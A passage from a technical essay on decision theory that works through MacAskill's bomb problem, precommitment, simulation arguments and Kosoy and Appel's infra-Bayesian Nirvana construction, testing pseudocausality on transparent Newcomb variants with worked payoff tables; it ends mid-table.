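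MacAskill draws a similar distinction but reaches a different conclusion. He would use causal decision theory to assess acts, characters and decision procedures separately. On this view, an agent who sees a full box acts rightly by taking both boxes, even though, if Omega is going to examine you, the best kind of agent to be is one who takes only one. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends its own use, so they deny that an act can be right if the right kind of agent would never perform it. Greene's experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about which experiment measures rationality.

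Whether infra-Bayesianism can reproduce the updateless choice is a separate question from whether that choice is rational. Answering the first question means taking the policy that looks best before any observation as the standard and finding which descriptions of the problem lead an agent to follow it. Someone who agrees with Schwarz can accept every theorem about those descriptions and still think the agent should take both boxes.

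### MacAskill's bomb

In MacAskill's best-known objection to functional decision theory, acting on a policy means losing your life rather than $1,000. You must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The Left box is free but contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left if it predicted that you would take Right. Otherwise, it left that box empty. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You learn from a note that it predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice or predict you again.

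A causal or evidential agent pays the $100. MacAskill argues that a functional agent takes Left, even though it can see the bomb. He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his principle that an agent who is certain of every option's outcome should choose the option with the best one. Taking Left violates this principle, and so does taking only one box when both are full. The two cases therefore differ in how much the agent gives up and in whether it sees the good outcome or the bad one.

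The predictor errs so rarely that Left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. Let L be the value in dollars that you place on your life, and suppose the predictor goes by what you would do on seeing the bomb. If you would take Left, you die only when the predictor errs, so your expected loss is L × 10⁻²⁴. If you would take Right, you almost certainly lose $100. A less reliable predictor can change which policy is better. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, but tries to target only people who will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, and a functional agent refuses. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so the agent would pay.

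Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, replied to MacAskill in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He compares an agent facing the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. The description of the problem includes the error rate, so it also includes the cases in which people who would take Left find no bomb. Demski thinks we should judge a policy by how it does over all these cases. He would regard the problem as completely different if we removed the predictor and just offered someone a bomb or a $100 fee, whereas for causal and evidential agents who already know what the boxes contain, it would be the same problem.

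The gambler comparison explains why the policy is good, but it leaves out part of MacAskill's objection. A gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. MacAskill and Demski disagree about whether a good policy gives the agent a reason to follow it in the rare case where doing so is disastrous. Demski thinks it does, because he evaluates the choice from the perspective before the observation. MacAskill doubts that this perspective should count. He suggests that judging by your old beliefs would wrongly have you choose an avocado sandwich if you once expected to prefer avocado but have since found that you prefer hummus. Demski replies that the best policy, even by your old beliefs, is to choose whichever you turn out to prefer. This answers the sandwich example but not the bomb, where the best policy doesn't prescribe the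 best act.

MacAskill's description also leaves open what the simulated agent sees, much as "Omega predicts your choice" was incomplete for transparent boxes. Another commenter on his essay considers both possibilities. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the prediction depends only on how you would respond to an empty box. If you plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, the predictor will leave Left empty. An updateless agent who sees a bomb therefore knows that the predictor erred, and pays the $100 as a causal agent would. MacAskill's objection applies only if the simulated agent sees the bomb. Philosophers and enthusiasts still argue about such cases. In a reply to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a defender of functional decision theory treats Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent Newcomb and Bomb as closely related problems.

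### Binding oneself in advance

Causal and evidential agents would both like to commit to taking one box if they hear about the game early enough. Suppose an agent can hand over a deposit of $1,001 that it will forfeit if it takes both boxes when both are full. Taking both would then leave it with $999,999, which is less than the million, so it takes one box under every theory discussed here. The deposit changes the payoffs, so the agent no longer faces the original choice.

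A causal agent will pay for such an arrangement only before Omega makes its prediction, while the arrangement can still cause the box to be full. An evidential agent will also pay after the prediction, as long as it has not seen the box, because making the arrangement is good evidence that the box is full. Once it has seen the million, it no longer has a reason to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action, it is rational to act predictably as if you had. An agent that follows functional decision theory gets the million without a deposit or any advance notice. Some causal decision theorists reject the inference. They agree that it was rational to want to bind yourself before the prediction, but hold that if you didn't, it is rational to take both boxes now because your situation has changed.

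Greene examines earlier attempts to give commitments this kind of authority. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. A plan to take one box meets this condition before the prediction but not after it, so the advice depends on which time we pick. Edward McClennen's "resolute" agent carries out plans that it actually resolved to follow, so it gains nothing if it first hears of the game after Omega has made its prediction. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" agent follows the strategy it would have chosen before it had any evidence. In a causal version of his theory, this agent must estimate the probability that the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect Omega, a plan to take one box gains $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and costs $1,000 if it is not, so the plan is worthwhile only if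 that probability is above about 0.001. Greene sees no clear way for an agent with no evidence to estimate this probability, and he suggests that functional theory may avoid the problem.

A more recent proposal, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), keeps the advice to take one box but justifies it as something like cooperation with your past self, a consideration that lies outside decision theory. This makes the disagreement easier to locate, because we can grant that your past self would have wanted you to leave the $1,000 and still ask why you should now do as it wished.

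### Being inside Omega's simulation

Omega might make its prediction by simulating the agent in front of a full Box B. If the simulation is detailed enough, an agent who sees a full box cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. This gives even a causal agent a reason to take one box, because the simulated agent's choice causes Omega to fill the box or leave it empty.

Let s be the probability that the agent is in the simulation, and suppose that it cares only about how much money the real agent gets. Suppose also that the real agent would take one box if it found Box B full and both if it found it empty. If our agent is simulated, taking one box gets the real agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better when

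s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

or s > 0.001. An agent who considers the two possibilities equally likely should take one box by a wide margin, without giving up causal decision theory.

However, this works only if Omega uses a simulation whose experiences the agent might be having. If Omega instead studied the agent's past behaviour, or reasoned about its code without running it, the agent would have no reason to suspect it was simulated. The simulated agent must also care about how much money the real agent gets. In the version of Bomb where the simulation sees the bomb, the commenter on MacAskill's essay imagines a person who cares only about what happens to *them*, whichever of the two they are. If they are simulated, their choice makes no difference to them, because the simulation ends as soon as they choose, but if they are real, taking Left kills them. Such a person takes Right,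 although another commenter points out that they would have bound themselves to take Left if they could have done so before opening their eyes. Updateless theory cannot represent their preferences directly, because it assigns value to complete histories of the world without marking which person in them is choosing.

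## How a predictor is written as a set of possible environments

Omega's prediction can depend on the agent's whole policy, but an environment has no access to that policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore use several environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made, and leave open which one the agent is in. They add an imaginary reward for proving Omega wrong, so a false prediction cannot lower a policy's score if the agent has some chance of disproving it.

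### The construction

We start from a policy-dependent environment ν, which gives the probability of each next observation for every policy. Four steps lead from ν to a choice of policy:

1. List every policy the agent could follow.
2. For each policy σ on the list, build an environment e_σ in which Omega expects the agent to follow σ. It has the probabilities that ν gives for an agent with policy σ, whatever policy the agent really has. We call σ the *hard-coded prediction* of e_σ.
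3. Add an imaginary outcome called *Nirvana*, which carries an infinite reward and ends the history. The agent reaches it as soon as it takes an action that σ does not prescribe.
4. Score each policy by its lowest expected payoff across all these environments, and follow the policy with the highest score.

In symbols, if h is the history so far and a is the agent's next action,

e_σ(h, a) = ν(σ, the observations in h) if σ prescribes a after h,
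e_σ(h, a) = Nirvana otherwise.

Each e_σ is an ordinary environment because σ is a fixed part of its description, so the next observation depends only on the history and the action.

V(π, σ) is the expected payoff of an agent that follows π when Omega expects σ. The score of π is the minimum of V(π, σ) over all σ. If Omega's prediction is correct, the agent never reaches Nirvana, so V(π, π) is the payoff that ν gives for π. If π departs from σ in a situation that has any chance of arising, the agent has some chance of reaching Nirvana, and the infinite reward there makes V(π, σ) infinite.

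The adversary minimises the payoff, so it avoids every prediction that the agent might expose. If this rules out every false prediction, only the true one is left, and the score of π is its actual payoff V(π, π). The policy with the highest score is then the one with the best expected payoff before any observation, which is the policy that updateless theory recommends. Letting the adversary randomise between predictions changes nothing, because an average that gives any weight to an infinite payoff is itself infinite.

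The infinite reward doesn't lead the agent to ignore the money and try to reach Nirvana, because no policy can guarantee that reward. Whatever policy the agent adopts, one of the environments has it hard-coded as the prediction, and in that environment the agent never reaches Nirvana. The worst case is therefore always finite.

Since the adversary can always pick the true prediction, a policy's score can be lower than its actual payoff but not higher. So if the policy with the best actual payoff has a score equal to that payoff, no other policy can score higher. To check the construction, we therefore only need to ask whether an agent with the best policy could expose every false prediction that would leave it worse off.

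### Ordinary Newcomb

In ordinary Newcomb there are two policies, and so two environments:

| Agent's policy | Omega expects one box | Omega expects both boxes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent's choice itself exposes a false prediction, and the agent is certain to make one. It takes one box.

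If we replace Nirvana with the ordinary payoffs, worst-case evaluation treats Omega's prediction as independent of the agent. An agent who takes one box when Omega expects both gets nothing, and an agent who takes both when Omega expects one gets $1,001,000. The worst case is then $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both.

The reward for a contradiction has to be high because the adversary seeks low payoffs. If a false prediction carried an infinite penalty, the adversary would always choose one, and every policy would score minus infinity. A penalty would work in ordinary Newcomb if we scored each policy by its best case. Kosoy prefers the worst case because it supports a guarantee that the best case doesn't. If the agent can learn the hypotheses it considers, and one of them is true of the world, then in the long run the agent gets at least the payoff that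 hypothesis guarantees, however the details it leaves open turn out.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent who is certain that Omega predicts correctly compares the same two payoffs, $1,000,000 and $1,000. The two approaches lead to different choices in counterfactual mugging.

### Counterfactual mugging

The mugger asks for $100 on heads, and on tails gives $10,000 to an agent who was predicted to pay on heads. An agent who would pay can expect ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and an agent who would refuse gets nothing either way.

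| Agent's policy | Mugger expects payment | Mugger expects refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | Nirvana with probability ½ | $4,950 |
| Refuse | Nirvana with probability ½ | $0 | $0 |

The agent can expose a false prediction if the coin lands heads, which has probability ½ whatever the mugger expects. If the coin lands tails, an agent who would have paid may get nothing and be unable to show that the mugger misjudged it. But the adversary must choose a prediction before the coin lands, and a ½ chance of Nirvana is enough to rule out a false one.

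Once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, since paying costs $100 and brings them nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent still pays because its update leaves the probability of heads at ½ and adds a constant for what it would have expected to gain from tails. An ordinary Bayesian discards tails and rescales the probability of heads to one.

If the mugger expects payment, this constant is ½ × $10,000 = $5,000, and paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950. If he expects refusal, the constant is zero, and refusing is worth $0. False predictions still lead to Nirvana, so after heads, paying scores $4,950 and refusing scores $0, the same as before the toss. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, if the agent prefers one plan to another after an observation, it would also have preferred that plan beforehand, as long as its plans for all other observations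 stay the same.

### XOR blackmail

The blackmailer sends his letter to owners he expects to pay $1,000 if they have no termites, and to owners he expects to refuse if they do. With a 1% chance of $1,000,000 of damage, the expected losses are

for an owner who pays: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,
for an owner who refuses: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

Termites are equally likely in both cases. A willingness to pay only changes when the letter arrives, and costs $990 on average.

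The owner can contradict a false prediction only if the letter arrives. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment, the letter arrives with 99% probability, and the owner contradicts the prediction by refusing. If he wrongly expects refusal, the letter arrives with only 1% probability, and the owner contradicts the prediction by paying. Both probabilities are positive, so the infinite reward rules out both false predictions. Each policy's score is therefore its actual expected payoff, and the agent refuses.

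In XOR blackmail, an evidential agent pays because, once it has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, while a causal agent refuses because paying cannot remove termites. The construction therefore agrees with evidential theory in ordinary Newcomb, with causal theory in XOR blackmail, and with neither in counterfactual mugging.

### Removing probability instead of adding a reward

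A later version of the theory does not use Nirvana. When the agent contradicts the hard-coded prediction, the probability of that branch disappears, so the remaining probabilities add up to less than one. Such an incomplete distribution is called a *contribution*, and the missing probability represents the probability of a logical contradiction.

This version measures losses on a scale where zero is the best possible outcome. The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability times its loss, so a missing branch adds nothing to it and a contradiction counts as zero loss. The adversary maximizes the expected loss, and the agent chooses the policy that minimizes this maximum.

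The formal model is a *supra-POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent whose observations may reveal only part of the state of its world. The current state and the agent's action determine a probability distribution over the next state. In a supra-POMDP, they determine a set of contributions instead of a single distribution.

For a problem with a predictor, each state consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far. The initial prediction can be any policy. If the agent's action agrees with the prediction, the prediction stays the same and ν gives the probabilities of the next observation. If the action disagrees, every next state has probability zero, and that course of events stops. Each new round starts with a new prediction, which can again be any policy.

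For XOR blackmail, the four combinations are:

| Owner's policy | Blackmailer expects | What remains | Missing probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Payment | Letter and no termites (0.99); termites and no letter (0.01) | 0 | $10,990 |
| Pay | Refusal | No letter and no termites (0.99) | 0.01 | $0 |
| Refuse | Payment | Termites and no letter (0.01) | 0.99 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | Refusal | No letter and no termites (0.99); letter and termites (0.01) | 0 | $10,000 |

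Suppose the owner would pay but the blackmailer expects a refusal. The letter then arrives only if there are termites, which has probability 0.01. Paying contradicts the prediction, so that 0.01 is removed along with the $1,000,000 of damage, leaving a 0.99 probability of losing nothing. The adversary does better with the true prediction, so paying scores a loss of $10,990.

If the owner would refuse, the expected loss is $10,000 under either prediction, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one over the other, and refusing still gets the right score. A false prediction of payment removes the 99% of cases without termites, but the owner would have lost nothing in those cases anyway. In the other 1%, no letter arrives and the termites do their damage. If contradictions instead earned an infinite reward, the false prediction would have been infinitely good for the owner.

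We must not rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If we did, an owner who refuses when the blackmailer expects payment would be certain to have termites and lose $1,000,000. The adversary would choose this prediction, and the agent would pay the blackmailer to avoid that loss.

Counterfactual mugging also works in this version, but narrowly. Loss is measured from the best outcome, receiving $10,000, so receiving nothing is a loss of $10,000 and paying $100 is a loss of $10,100. An agent who pays has an expected loss of ½ × $10,100 = $5,050 if the mugger expects payment. If he expects refusal, the branch with heads disappears and the expected loss is ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. The adversary therefore prefers the true prediction by only $50. An agent who refuses has a loss of $10,000, so the agent pays.

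The margin is small because a contradiction now gives the agent no more reward than the best ordinary outcome. The same is true if we keep Nirvana but give it the maximum reward instead of an infinite one. The theory's developers warn that a finite reward may not rule out false predictions when the agent could expose them only in very unlikely situations or far in the future.

Suppose we change the mugger's game so that the coin lands heads only 0.5% of the time and the agent can walk away with $1,000 before the toss. If the mugger predicts correctly, playing with a policy of paying on heads is worth 0.005 × (−$100) + 0.995 × $10,000 = $9,949.50. But if the mugger wrongly expects refusal, the agent gets nothing on tails, and the contradiction on heads counts as $10,000, so the expected payoff is only 0.005 × $10,000 = $50. The adversary chooses this false prediction, so the agent walks away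 with $1,000. If the contradiction counted as an infinite reward, the agent would play. Repeated play can also help, because it gives the agent more chances to expose the false prediction.

Kosoy and Appel nonetheless came to consider the finite reward cleaner, because it simplifies the mathematics and fits better with the theory of learning.

### Whether we get out only what we put in

One critic calls the Nirvana trick an artificial intervention because the modeller decides that false predictions should not count, gives them infinite value, and then uses a rule that ignores infinite values. The critic argues that crossing out these cases would have the same effect, so infra-Bayesianism contributes nothing to the solution, though it might if the infinite value arose naturally from the theory. The critic also sees the trick's failure in transparent Newcomb as a sign that it only returns what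 the modeller put in.

If we already know which problem the agent faces, the policy-dependent environment ν gives the payoff of every policy, so we can pick the best one without constructing anything else. The theory's developers say it is a kind of cheating to assume the agent starts with the correct hypothesis.

However, Nirvana differs slightly from crossing cases out. To cross out false predictions, we compare the agent's whole policy with the policy Omega expects and delete every mismatch. Nirvana depends only on what the agent actually does, so a mismatch that never shows up in its actions remains. This is why crossing cases out would succeed in transparent Newcomb while Nirvana fails. Nirvana has the advantage of working with ordinary environments, which need no access to the agent's policy.

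#### Deriving Nirvana from an update

In 2021, the theory's developers showed how Nirvana can arise without a special rule. They start from a *third-person hypothesis*, which describes the world from the outside and treats the agent's actions as part of what happens. For ordinary Newcomb, the hypothesis allows one history in which the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 and another in which it takes both and gets $1,000, without specifying which occurs. To find what a policy would lead to, we update the hypothesis on the agent following that policy, which excludes every history the policy could not produce.

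As in counterfactual mugging, an infra-Bayesian update has to assign a value to the excluded cases. When the agent sees heads, it still cares about what it would have received on tails, but when it settles on a policy, it no longer cares about histories that would have required a different one. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the simplest options are to value the excluded histories at 0 or at 1.

Suppose that a hypothesis contains two distributions. According to one, the agent follows the policy with probability 0.2, and according to the other, with probability 0.8. In both, following the policy yields a reward of 0.5. The values after the update are:

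| Probability of following the policy | Value if excluded histories count as 0 | Value if excluded histories count as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

Excluded histories should get the maximum reward of 1, as they do with Nirvana, because the worst case then comes from the distribution that made the policy likely. If they got 0, the worst case would come from the distribution that made the policy unlikely, which is a less sensible guide to the policy's consequences. For example, when we update the hypothesis for ordinary Newcomb on the agent taking one box, the history in which it takes both gets the maximum reward, and the worst case is the history in which it gets $1,000,000.

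Treating a contradiction as an empty set of possibilities gives the same value. Adding a possibility to a set can lower the worst case but never raise it, so the empty set has the highest worst case. By convention, this is infinity, or 1 if rewards cannot exceed 1.

This answers the complaint that the value of a contradiction is arbitrary. It does not free the modeller from having to choose a suitable hypothesis, as the *cosmic ray problem* illustrates. An agent can go left for a reward of 0.4 or right for a reward of 0.5. Cosmic rays might flip its decision and damage it, in which case it gets 0. Suppose the modeller uses a single distribution in which the agent goes left with probability 0.999, and goes right only because of cosmic rays, with probability 0.001. After the update, the two actions are worth

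left: 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006,
right: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999.

The agent goes right only because the hypothesis made this so unlikely. Now suppose the modeller believes that going right would bring on the cosmic rays. A better hypothesis contains two distributions, one in which the agent certainly goes left and one in which it certainly goes right and the rays strike. Going left is now worth 0.4 and going right 0, so the agent goes left. To avoid rewarding the agent just for being unpredictable, a hypothesis should include, for each policy, a possibility in which the agent is likely to follow that policy. The construction does this by listing every policy, but the modeller still has to specify what happens under each one.

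#### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy pointed out to the critic that the version with missing probability needs no Nirvana state, because the transition has no probability after a contradiction. This removes the imaginary reward from the description of the world. The critic could still ask why missing probability should count as zero loss, and the 2021 derivation offers an answer.

Kosoy considers this a detail, however. Her main reply is that causal and evidential theory are poor standards of comparison because they assume the agent already knows how the world works, and she would rather compare agents that have to learn this. Classical reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards by trial and error, succeed in ordinary Newcomb but can fail to approach the best payoff in other Newcomb-like games, even after playing many times. An infra-Bayesian learner provably approaches the best payoff if the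 problem is pseudocausal. She adds that this result describes a standard for learning agents to meet, not a practical algorithm. The critic agreed that decision theory should not ignore learning but was not persuaded by the overall approach.

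## Why the pseudocausal description fails for transparent Newcomb

The pseudocausal description hard-codes Omega's prediction and rewards the agent for contradicting it. This gives a policy its true payoff only if the agent could contradict every false prediction that would leave it worse off. In transparent Newcomb, under the full-box rule and with an Omega that never errs, the agent can never contradict some of these predictions. The agent therefore values a policy that earns $1,000,000 the same as one that earns $1,000.

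### The four worst cases

A pseudocausal description contains only bare histories. If Omega never errs, three histories can occur:

- Box B is full and the agent takes only Box B, for $1,000,000.
- Box B is empty and the agent takes only Box B, for $0.
- Box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes, for $1,000.

In the fourth history the agent takes both boxes when Box B is full, which would mean Omega had made a mistake. A policy's score is the lowest payoff among the histories it doesn't contradict. We ignore the histories it does contradict because a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome.

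| Policy (if full / if empty) | Histories that remain | Worst case | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | Full, takes one; empty, takes one | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | Full, takes one; empty, takes both | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2/1 | Empty, takes one | $0 | $0 |
| 2/2 | Empty, takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Policies 2/1 and 2/2 get the right scores, but 1/1 and 1/2 score far too low. If Omega is perfect, an agent with policy 1/2 would never see an empty box. But the adversary can choose the history in which the agent sees an empty box and takes both boxes, because that history is consistent with its policy. Policy 1/2 therefore scores $1,000, the same as 2/2.

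The scores depend only on how the agent responds to an empty box, even though the true payoffs depend mostly on how it responds to a full one.

The version of the theory that removes probability instead of adding a reward gives the same ranking. If we count $1,000,000 as a loss of 0, $1,000 as a loss of 0.999 and $0 as a loss of 1, the worst-case loss is 1 for 1/1 and 2/1, and 0.999 for 1/2 and 2/2.

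The description is true, because it includes the history that really occurs. It also correctly guarantees at least $1,000 for policy 1/2, which actually earns $1,000,000. But it doesn't favour 1/2 over 2/2. An agent that plays many times can meet the guarantee whether it takes one box or two when it sees a full box.

A slight influence from elsewhere can break the tie the wrong way. Suppose the agent gives 99% to this description and 1% to the earlier hypothesis that somebody filled Box B with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, without considering the agent. Under that hypothesis, 2/2 scored $301,000 and 1/2 scored $300,700. The combined scores are

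for 2/2: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $301,000 = $4,000,
for 1/2: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $300,700 = $3,997.

The agent adopts 2/2, and Omega leaves Box B empty. The agent loses nearly a million dollars because of a $3 difference between the combined scores, which comes entirely from a hypothesis it considers very unlikely.

Seeing the million does not help either, because an infra-Bayesian update keeps a constant for what the agent would have received in situations that did not arise. This is also why the agent pays in counterfactual mugging. An ordinary Bayesian in front of a full box would conclude that Omega didn't expect it to take both, and would discard the possibility that Omega did.

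Suppose the agent had planned to take both boxes if Box B was empty, and now sees that it is full. If Omega expected it to take one box in this situation, taking one is worth $1,000,000 and taking both leads to Nirvana. If Omega expected policy 2/2, a full box had probability zero, so only the constant $1,000 remains, whatever the agent does now. The worst case is $1,000 for both actions, so the agent is indifferent between them, as it was before the game. Kosoy and Appel's result on consistent planning requires this, because an update preserves ties as well as preferences.

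### How a false prediction protects itself

The table below shows the outcome of each combination of a policy and a hard-coded prediction. Predictions 1/1 and 1/2 share a column because both say the agent will one-box if the box is full. Both therefore lead Omega to fill the box, and an agent who sees a full box can contradict only that shared part.

| Agent's policy | Omega expects 1/1 or 1/2 (box full) | Omega expects 2/1 (box empty) | Omega expects 2/2 (box empty) |
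|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $1,000,000 | $0 | Nirvana |
| 1/2 | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000 |
| 2/1 | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana |
| 2/2 | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 |

If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million, it fills Box B, the agent takes both, and the mistake is obvious. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves Box B empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't show that it would have taken only one box.

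An agent who finds Box B empty can contradict what Omega expected it to do with an empty box. If it takes both boxes, it refutes the prediction 2/1, and if it takes only one, it refutes 2/2. But it can't refute both predictions, so the adversary can always choose the other one, which also keeps the box empty and matches everything the agent does.

In transparent Newcomb, Omega's prediction determines whether the agent ever faces the situation that the prediction is about. The construction succeeds in ordinary Newcomb, where the agent always faces the choice that Omega predicts, and in counterfactual mugging, where a coin that the mugger cannot influence determines whether the agent faces it. The predictors in those two problems can be perfect too, so Omega's perfection alone does not cause the failure in transparent Newcomb.

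The adversary can use a mistaken prediction even though we have assumed that Omega makes no mistakes. This is because "Omega is right about what the agent would do" is a statement about the agent's whole policy, which cannot be expressed using only bare histories. With bare histories, we can state only the weaker condition that nothing the agent does contradicts Omega's prediction. The two are equivalent if the agent is certain to make the predicted choice, but they differ here.

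### The 2020 condition

Kosoy and Appel gave a general condition for a belief function to be pseudocausal in 2020. Write Θ(π) for the set of distributions over histories that a belief function Θ assigns to policy π, leaving out any distribution with a chance of Nirvana. A history is *compatible* with a policy if, at every point in the history where the agent acts, it takes the action that the policy prescribes. Then Θ is pseudocausal if, for all policies π and π′ and every distribution P,

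if P is in Θ(π), and π′ is compatible with every history that has positive probability under P, then P is in Θ(π′).

In other words, the possibilities open to an agent cannot depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. (The full definition also covers distributions that carry a constant, as after an update, but we don't need these here.)

The condition holds automatically when the possibilities come from a set of environments. Suppose an agent with policy π interacts with an environment, and the result is P. If a second agent's policy π′ differs from π only in situations that have probability zero under P, the environment receives the same actions in every situation that occurs, so it produces P again. If the environment is possible for the first agent, it is also possible for the second, so P is possible for both.

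For transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega, each policy leads to a single history with certainty:

- Θ(1/1) and Θ(1/2) contain only "full, takes one".
- Θ(2/1) contains only "empty, takes one".
- Θ(2/2) contains only "empty, takes both".

The history in Θ(2/2) is compatible with policy 1/2, which also takes both boxes when Box B is empty. The condition therefore requires Θ(1/2) to contain this history, but it doesn't. Policies 2/1 and 1/1 violate the condition in the same way, because "empty, takes one" is compatible with 1/1 but missing from Θ(1/1).

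Making the description pseudocausal means adding the missing histories, which a perfect Omega rules out. Θ(1/2) would then contain "full, takes one" and "empty, takes both", and Θ(1/1) would contain "full, takes one" and "empty, takes one". These are the sets in the first table of this section, with worst cases of $1,000 and $0.

The pseudocausality condition also ensures that a false prediction never leaves an agent worse off than its worst case under a correct prediction. Suppose Omega expects π but the agent follows π′, and let P be a distribution in Θ(π). If some history with positive probability under P is incompatible with π′, the agent has a chance of reaching Nirvana, so the prediction is infinitely good for it. Otherwise, the condition places P in Θ(π′), so the agent does no worse than its worst case if Omega had predicted it correctly. Transparent Newcomb violates this bound, because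 an agent with policy 1/2 gets $1,000 if Omega takes it for a 2/2 agent and $1,000,000 if Omega predicts it correctly.

#### Could a better set of environments work?

So far we have used one environment for each policy. We can show with a short argument that no other choice of environments avoids the tie, as long as the payoffs match the contents of the boxes.

We want a set of environments in which 2/2 has a worst case of $1,000. Some environment in the set must then give a 2/2 agent an expected payoff of exactly $1,000. This environment cannot show the agent a full box with positive probability, because taking both boxes would then yield either $1,001,000 or Nirvana, and the average would exceed $1,000. It therefore always shows an empty box. An agent with policy 1/2 acts like a 2/2 agent when Box B is empty, so it also gets $1,000 in this environment. Its worst case cannot be higher than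 that, whatever other environments are in the set.

The argument depends on some environment in the set having the lowest payoff. If the payoffs approached $1,000 without reaching it, every environment could show a full box with a tiny nonzero probability. One of the repairs relies on this possibility.

Adding hidden states to the environments would not help either. The theory's developers proved in 2021 that a large class of models with hidden states always yields pseudocausal belief functions, up to a rescaling of payoffs. In these models, the agent influences what happens only by acting in whatever state it is in, and an action may lead to a contradiction. An acausal description must also use the agent's policy to narrow down the initial state before anything happens.

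### The 2025 definition

A later definition applies to problems instead of belief functions. It considers only whether a policy is *optimal*, meaning that no policy has a higher true expected payoff. A problem satisfies pseudocausality in this sense if it has an optimal policy π\* with the following property:

for every policy π, if all the histories that can occur when the agent follows π and Omega predicts it correctly are compatible with π\*, then π is also optimal.

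An agent might follow π\* while Omega expects π. If the agent might contradict this prediction, an infinite reward for contradictions keeps the adversary from choosing π as the prediction. If the agent cannot contradict it, the agent gets exactly what a correctly predicted π agent would get. The definition requires π to be optimal in this case, so the agent loses nothing. The score of π\* is therefore its true payoff. Other policies cannot score above their true payoffs, so every policy with the highest score is optimal.

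A finite reward for contradictions does not always deter the adversary in a single round, so the published theorem for the version with missing probability concerns repeated play. For problems that satisfy the definition, the agent's best worst-case loss converges to the lowest loss possible in the real problem as the agent gives more and more weight to later rounds. Policies that are optimal for the construction in this limit are also optimal for the real problem.

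Transparent Newcomb has two optimal policies, 1/1 and 1/2, and neither has the required property:

- For π\* = 1/2, consider π = 2/2. Its only history, "empty, takes both", is compatible with 1/2, but 2/2 earns just $1,000.
- For π\* = 1/1, consider π = 2/1. Its only history, "empty, takes one", is compatible with 1/1, but 2/1 earns nothing.

The problem fails the 2025 definition because of the same two pairs of policies that violate the 2020 condition, but the definitions differ in general. The 2020 condition compares every pair of policies regardless of their payoffs, so whether it holds does not depend on what the agent wants. The 2025 definition allows a false prediction to go unexposed if the prediction does not lower the optimal policy's payoff.

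For a single policy-dependent environment, each Θ(π) contains just one distribution, and the 2020 condition is stricter than the 2025 definition. If all the histories of π are compatible with an optimal policy π\*, the 2020 condition requires Θ(π\*) to contain the distribution of π, so the two policies have the same distribution and the same payoff. Any problem that meets the 2020 condition therefore meets the 2025 definition. The converse is false, because the empty-box rule meets the 2025 definition but not the 2020 condition.

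### Testing the empty-box rule

Under the empty-box rule, Omega decides whether to fill Box B by predicting how the agent would respond to finding it empty. If Omega never errs, policy 1/1 leads to "full, takes one", policy 2/1 leads to "full, takes both", and policies 1/2 and 2/2 both lead to "empty, takes both". No policy leads to "empty, takes one".

Read literally, the 2020 condition fails for two histories. This is an original calculation, not a published result. The history "full, takes one" is in Θ(1/1) and is compatible with policy 1/2, which takes one box when Box B is full. The condition therefore requires this history to be in Θ(1/2), but Θ(1/2) contains only "empty, takes both". Similarly, "full, takes both" is in Θ(2/1) and is compatible with 2/2, but it is not in Θ(2/2).

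Kosoy and Appel enlarge each set with every element that could not lower the worst case under any assignment of payoffs, but this does not fix the pseudocausal description. Suppose we assign a payoff of 1 to "empty, takes both" and 0 to "full, takes one". Adding "full, takes one" to Θ(1/2) would then lower the worst case from 1 to 0, so the enlarged set does not include it.

With the actual payoffs, though, adding the missing histories does no harm:

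| Policy (if full / if empty) | Histories that remain | Worst case | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | Full, takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | Full, takes one; empty, takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2/1 | Full, takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
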